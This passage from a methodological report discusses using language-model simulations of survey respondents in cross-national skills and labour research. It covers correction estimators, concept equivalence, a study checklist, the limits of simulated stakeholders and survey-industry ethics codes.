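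Interviews raise r, but each simulated case then needs its own interview, so the supply of cases is no longer unlimited. If only the people in the sample have been interviewed, there is nobody else to simulate and the saving is zero. This method works best with large panels whose members have already answered many related questions for another purpose.

### Correcting machine-coded documents

The same estimator works for documents, where it is far more useful. The model codes every paragraph, people code a random sample of them, and researchers add the average difference between the human and model codes to the model's overall figure. In the example of the two skills strategies, the model's coding gave shares of 39% for country A and 31% for country B, when the true share was 40% in both. A large random sample would show average differences of +1 and +9 percentage points, and adding these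 to the model's figures gives 40% for both countries.

The sample has to include paragraphs the model left unmarked, since those contain the cases it missed. Each language also needs its own sample.

In that example, the correlation between human and machine codes is 0.85 in country A and 0.69 in country B. By the formula 1 − r², and with many more paragraphs than people could read, 100 human-coded paragraphs are worth about 370 in A and 190 in B. Models are much better at identifying what a paragraph is about than at predicting what a stranger thinks, so a project with a small budget for human work gains more from using them to code paragraphs.

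### When the term means different things

Suppose the corrected averages for "How serious is skills mismatch in your country?" are 6.8 in Germany and 5.0 in England. The correction guarantees only that these are close to what a survey of Germans and English people would have found. If the Germans were thinking of people who have left their *Beruf* (the occupation they trained for) and the English were thinking of unused abilities, both the survey and the corrected simulation compare two different things. More respondents would make the averages more precise but would not fix this.

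The correction has to be made before data collection, in the wording of the question, which should name the gap and the institutions it depends on. For example, it could ask how many workers hold a higher qualification than someone would need to get their job today, and state that recognised vocational certificates count as qualifications. Real respondents need the same definition, or the human and simulated answers will differ for that reason alone. The definition should also be neutral, because a prompt that praises Germany's apprenticeships while describing them will probably get a favourable answer about them.

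People who know each country's training system should then review the concept as well as the translation. They can say what the nearest institution is, whether it has the same powers, and whether ordinary workers would recognise the description. If a country has no counterpart for the concept, researchers should leave it out of the comparison for that question.

A crossed design shows how much is still going wrong. The researcher chooses several prompt languages, country labels and wordings and runs every combination. With English, German and French, with Germany, England and Switzerland, and with a vague question, a defined one and a defined one that describes the institutions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions. Each needs a few paraphrases, so that chance differences in phrasing don't pass for effects of language. Here are some invented results, averaged over the three languages:

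| | Vague question | Defined question |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| England | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Difference | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Most of the difference between the countries disappears when the question includes a definition of over-qualification. The labour markets may still differ in ways the definition leaves out, such as over-skilling, but the 1.8 points cannot be reported as a difference in over-qualification. Similarly, if the gap between Germany and England were large in German prompts and absent in English ones, the prompt language would be causing it.

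No published study seems to have crossed all three factors. Wang's experiment came closest, crossing the country label with named scale ends. Varying one factor at a time would have hidden how much the label's effect depended on the scale. Researchers can use the full design to find bad questions before paying for a human sample, but answers that stay the same across all 27 versions could still be wrong.

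### A checklist for a cross-national study

1. Write down the claim the study should support. A ranking, a gap in points, a degree of disagreement and the effect of a policy each need a different test.
2. Define the concept and its institutions, and have an expert in each country review the definition. Decide in advance which answers from the experts would remove a country or a question.
3. Look for existing survey data first. If there are any, calculate what the average of neighbouring countries would predict, since a simulation that can't beat it adds nothing.
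4. Draw the personas from the same population in every country. Include the person's first language, and delete any fact that gives away the answer.
5. Name both ends of every answer scale in words. Run the crossed design on a few personas and rewrite questions whose country differences depend on language or wording.
6. Use at least two current models. Record their exact versions, the settings and the date, and report the share of usable answers in each language.
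7. Recruit a random human sample in each country. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no minimum size that suits every study, because the number depends on response rates, variation and the groups of interest. As a guide, if answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting a difference of 0.5 points between two countries usually takes about 390 people in each.
8. Keep the people used for choosing prompts or training the model separate from those used for the correction.
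9. Report the between-country correlation for each question, and the level error, spread ratio and individual-level accuracy for each country. Include the correlation within regions.
10. Publish the human-only estimate beside the corrected one, with intervals for both. If the corrected interval is no narrower, report the survey and leave the simulation out.

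## Whether simulated stakeholders can stand in for real ones

The corrections that work best need answers from real people, and sometimes there aren't any. An international agency might want to know how workers in a dozen countries without recent surveys would react to a training levy. A good case for simulating them has five premises:

1. Surveys reach some countries and groups late or never.
2. Language models hold information about these people.
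3. That information is comparable across countries.
4. A simulation beats the alternatives the agency actually has.
5. Using one doesn't displace the people concerned.

Each premise has some merit, but the first two are in tension, because a model has probably learned less about groups that have been surveyed less.

### People whom surveys miss

Survey coverage has gaps. Most countries have no results from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, and those that took part in both rounds did so up to eleven years apart. A national sample of 1,000 people may include only a few migrant care workers.

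Often, though, real stakeholders haven't been surveyed because nobody has paid for it. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), points out that online panels of real people are still fairly cheap. An agency that can afford a simulation can often afford a few hundred real answers. Online panels do miss people who are offline, in danger or very few in number, but that supports using simulation only for those people.

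A model may still know something about people who have never answered a survey, because it may have learned from court cases, union leaflets and newspaper reports about them in several languages. But the obstacles that stop interviewers from reaching people tend to stop writers too. Rothschild and colleagues expect simulated answers to be least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, though they present this as likely rather than measured.

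The evidence is mixed on whether scarce data explains the models' errors. Wang and colleagues, in their review of human simulations, cite higher accuracy for the United States than for Japan or South Africa, but survey researchers know Japan and South Africa well. In Eriksson and colleagues' tests, models did about equally badly on what is distinctive about African and Western societies. The Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", which are simulated versions of particular people, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Republicans must be among the most polled people in the world, so scarce data can't be the only problem.

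Models also go out of date. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of social media users, who became more worried about privacy after March 2018. A model trained on earlier text would not have predicted the change. Current models can search the web for newer material, but this helps only if someone has written about the people being simulated.

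### The same procedure and the available alternatives

Simulated answers can be less accurate for some countries than for others, even when every country gets the same model, persona format and questions on the same day. Wang's simulated averages, for example, were much further off in Bulgaria than in Finland. Comparing countries is therefore harder than it looks, even though simulations follow a more uniform procedure than most human surveys.

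The agency could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether workers in each country prefer a levy or a tax credit. The simulation can still be useful for this, because an error that raises all of a country's ratings equally does not change their order. But the agency could not use it to say that Finns support the levy more than Bulgarians do.

If other surveys have already asked a question, the average of neighbouring countries' answers is hard for a simulation to beat. For a new question there is no such average, and the realistic alternatives are an official's guess, advice from people who know the country, or a few telephone calls. GPT-4 predicted the results of American experiments at least as well as human forecasters did, so a model might well beat an official in Geneva guessing about Moldova, though nobody seems to have tested this. A few telephone calls are harder to beat than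 they might seem, because even Peng and colleagues' detailed agents estimated averages only about as accurately as a random sample of ten people would.

Election forecasts from synthetic and real polls can both be checked against the actual vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* does this for 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 points for averages of real polls from the same day. Verasight has an interest in this result too, and a gap of this size across only 14 races could be chance. But public opinion in American elections is about as well documented as it is anywhere, so the result is not encouraging for places with less data.

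A simulation can also do harm that an official's guess doesn't, because everyone recognises the guess for what it is, but 5,000 simulated answers look like a survey. Standard software would give them a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, which doesn't measure how wrong the model is.

### Checking a simulation without the people it replaces

Researchers can run a model as often as they like, so they know the simulated average almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty about the level error comes from the real average. Suppose they survey 100 workers, whose answers have a standard deviation of 2.5. They can then estimate both the model's level error and the workers' average support to within about half a point, so they no longer need the simulation to estimate that support.

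Checking simulated answers against real ones is therefore useful only if the result carries over to something nobody has measured yet, such as a later question or another country. Rothschild and colleagues describe a "validate-then-simulate" approach, in which researchers establish that simulated and real answers agree well enough before generating more. They also warn that good performance on one task may not extend to another, and may not last, because companies update their models without notice. New questions are a particular problem, and in Verasight's earlier tests neither a newer model nor extra facts about each person reliably improved accuracy.

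Carrying a check over to another country sounds more promising. Suppose nobody has surveyed country T, but its neighbours' surveyed support for the levy averages 6.0. The model gives 7.2 for the neighbours and 7.5 for T. If its error in T is the same as next door, the corrected figure is

7.5 − (7.2 − 6.0) = 6.3

The same sum can be written as

6.0 + (7.5 − 7.2) = 6.3

The corrected figure is the neighbours' average plus 0.3, the simulated difference between T and its neighbours, which is the only part that comes from the model.

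Write m for the simulated difference and d for the real one. The neighbours' average alone is wrong by d, and the corrected figure is wrong by d − m. Over many countries, the correction reduces the average squared error only if

E(dm) / E(m²) > 1/2

When a model puts a country one point above its neighbours, the real gap has to average more than half a point in the same direction for the model to pass. Models hardly captured the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, so there is little reason yet to expect them to pass. Researchers could find out by treating each surveyed country in turn as if it were T.

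Passing would still not quite be enough, because T may differ from its neighbours in whatever causes the model's errors. For example, a model could do well on the OECD's survey of teachers in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan but still fail in Turkmenistan, where the government tightly controls the press. The neighbours would need to resemble T in how much people write about the country, who those people are and how freely they can write. Similar incomes or a shared history don't guarantee that. A harder test would develop the correction using the most-surveyed countries and apply it to the least-surveyed ones. If the errors didn't grow, extending the method to countries with no surveys would be more reasonable.

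### What a union can do that its simulation can't

Even if a model perfectly predicted a metalworkers' union's position, including that it would accept the levy in return for two paid training days a year, the ministry would have valuable information but no agreement. The real union can refuse to sign, hold out for a third day or call a strike. If it signs and the ministry later drops the training days, the union can point to the signed text and campaign against the minister. Members may also accept a levy they dislike because their own representatives negotiated it.

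Even an accurate prediction gives the ministry only information about the union, and the union still has the power to refuse, bargain and complain. Sometimes the union has no position to predict yet, because its delegates work out what they want by arguing over a draft.

Agnew and colleagues make a related argument about people who take part in research and AI development. They reviewed 16 proposals, including three commercial products, for replacing these participants with models. The reasons given were speed, cost, more diverse data and protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome practical obstacles such as invented facts and poor coverage of minority opinion, but argue that replacement would still conflict with three values.

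Representation, as Agnew and colleagues use the word, requires someone to act in people's interests and respond when those interests change. Inclusion requires participants to have power over the process, including the rights to withhold data, opt out and resist. Human participants can also report an unethical project to a regulator or a newspaper, which a model won't do. Understanding depends on researchers being able to imagine themselves in a participant's place. If an alien in a laboratory clicked "2" on a preference scale, the researcher would have no idea whether it preferred anything. Models are less foreign than that because they learn from human text, but Agnew and colleagues think researchers' ability to imagine themselves in a model's place is still quite limited.

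The argument from inclusion seems right for consultations and weaker for ordinary surveys. A worker who picks 6 on a scale has little power over the levy, but she can decline to answer, and once a thousand people like her have answered, the ministry cannot change the result. But the ministry could rerun a simulation with different prompts until it liked the answer, and nobody outside the ministry would know. The argument from understanding matters most when researchers want to explain why people object. A model that reliably predicted support would be useful even if researchers could not imagine themselves in its place.

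Defenders of simulation can reply that some people already have no say in decisions, so simulation cannot take it from them. If a ministry refuses to consult undocumented workers, simulated objections might at least alert an official to a problem. But the ministry could also claim to have heard from these workers. Agnew and colleagues suggest letting the people concerned help set the agenda and monitor whether the substitutes reflect their views. A migrants' association could do this by correcting the simulated answers, but the ministry would then be consulting the association and using the simulation only as a draft.

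Where criticism is dangerous, protection from harm is the best of the four reasons to use simulated stakeholders, since a simulated worker can't lose her job. But workers who are too afraid to talk to interviewers are also too afraid to write about their complaints, so those complaints may be missing from the model's training text.

People whose answers go into a simulation also have a stake in it. *Code in Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, an American industry body, warns that participants may not expect researchers to use their data for simulated respondents, and advises researchers to explain such uses clearly when they ask for consent. This protects study participants, but not people whose public writing trained the model.

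Whether simulation replaces consulting real people therefore depends mostly on the ministry. For example, it could commit to a date and budget for the real consultation before anyone runs the model.

### Pilots, objections and preparation

Simulation is easiest to defend when its output is a list of things to check. Rothschild and colleagues rank three uses by risk, starting with tests of a draft questionnaire. Having a model complete the draft hundreds of times can reveal ambiguous wording or a combination of answers that sends people to the wrong question. Checking a false warning wastes a few minutes. The runs may also help researchers decide which groups to recruit in larger numbers for the real survey.

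Filling in missing answers is riskier. Statisticians have long done this with explicit models whose assumptions others can inspect, but a language model's reasons for an answer are mostly hidden. The risk grows when few people from the group answered the real survey, which is when researchers most want help. Replacing respondents entirely is the riskiest of the three. Rothschild and colleagues consider it largely outside the usual framework for analysing survey errors, which assumes human respondents.

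Using a model to find objections is closer to testing a questionnaire. Simulated reactions have included most of the concerns people raised about past policy changes, along with an unknown number of concerns that nobody had. Before meeting the metalworkers, an official could ask a model what they, a chamber of commerce and a home-care agency might dislike about the levy, then check each point against the draft law. If the draft accidentally charges firms twice for apprentices, the official can correct it before the meeting.

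Officials risk letting the simulated objections set the agenda. They can reduce this risk by starting the meeting with an open question and not sharing their own list until the union has answered. Afterwards they should record what the model missed. Records from several consultations in several countries would show where the preparation helps, without an extra survey.

### Current users and professional rules

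According to Rothschild and colleagues, companies already sell samples made up entirely of simulated answers, though simulated respondents and AI interviewers are still relatively uncommon in survey research. Political campaigns are another market. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups of hundreds or even thousands of simulated voters, whom a campaign could question without talking to a real voter.

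Established survey organisations are more sceptical. Pew's digital twins estimated the public mood poorly. They also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, states its position in the title of *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. Both organisations collect human data, so they have an interest in the answer, but Pew's findings agree with those of researchers who have no such interest.

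It is harder to tell how much governments and international bodies rely on simulated respondents. The OECD's comparison of skills debates used a model to analyze documents, not to simulate citizens. The simulations of Canadian and Gulf opinion were research studies, and neither is evidence that a government acted on simulated answers.

Two professional codes now cover the practice. AAPOR's members amended theirs, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, in June 2026. The other is the 2025 code of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and Esomar, a worldwide association for market and opinion research. The ICC states that this code is mandatory for Esomar's members. The table compares the two.

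| | AAPOR | ICC/Esomar |
|---|---|---|
| Calling simulated answers a "poll" or "survey" | Not allowed | No specific rule |
| Telling clients | Required | Required |
| Telling the public | Required when results are published | Required if AI or synthetic data played a significant role |
| Human checks | State what researchers validated and how, or that this is unknown | State the extent of human oversight |
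| Number of human respondents | Required | No specific rule |
| Minimum accuracy | None | None |

AAPOR's code differs most in restricting the words researchers can use. It reserves "participants" for human beings and requires researchers to make clear when a study mixes human and simulated answers. An agency that had simulated 5,000 Greek workers could publish the results, but not as a survey of 5,000 Greek workers. In their template statement for such a study, Rothschild and colleagues also tell readers that synthetic responses have no margin of error.

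Neither the AAPOR code nor the ICC/Esomar code sets a standard of accuracy for simulations. A bad simulation could still breach their general duties, because AAPOR forbids knowingly choosing methods that mislead and ICC/Esomar requires research to suit the population it describes. Rothschild and colleagues deliberately avoid prescribing how to validate a simulation, because the right check depends on the task. This is sensible for a general code, but a cross-national study could comply even if its errors varied widely between countries.

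AAPOR already requires researchers to report how many human responses came from each source of respondents. They could also report the number for each country, so that readers of a study of 55 countries would see if nobody in 20 of them had answered a question. A ministry that prompts a chatbot itself may not belong to AAPOR, but it could publish the same figures.
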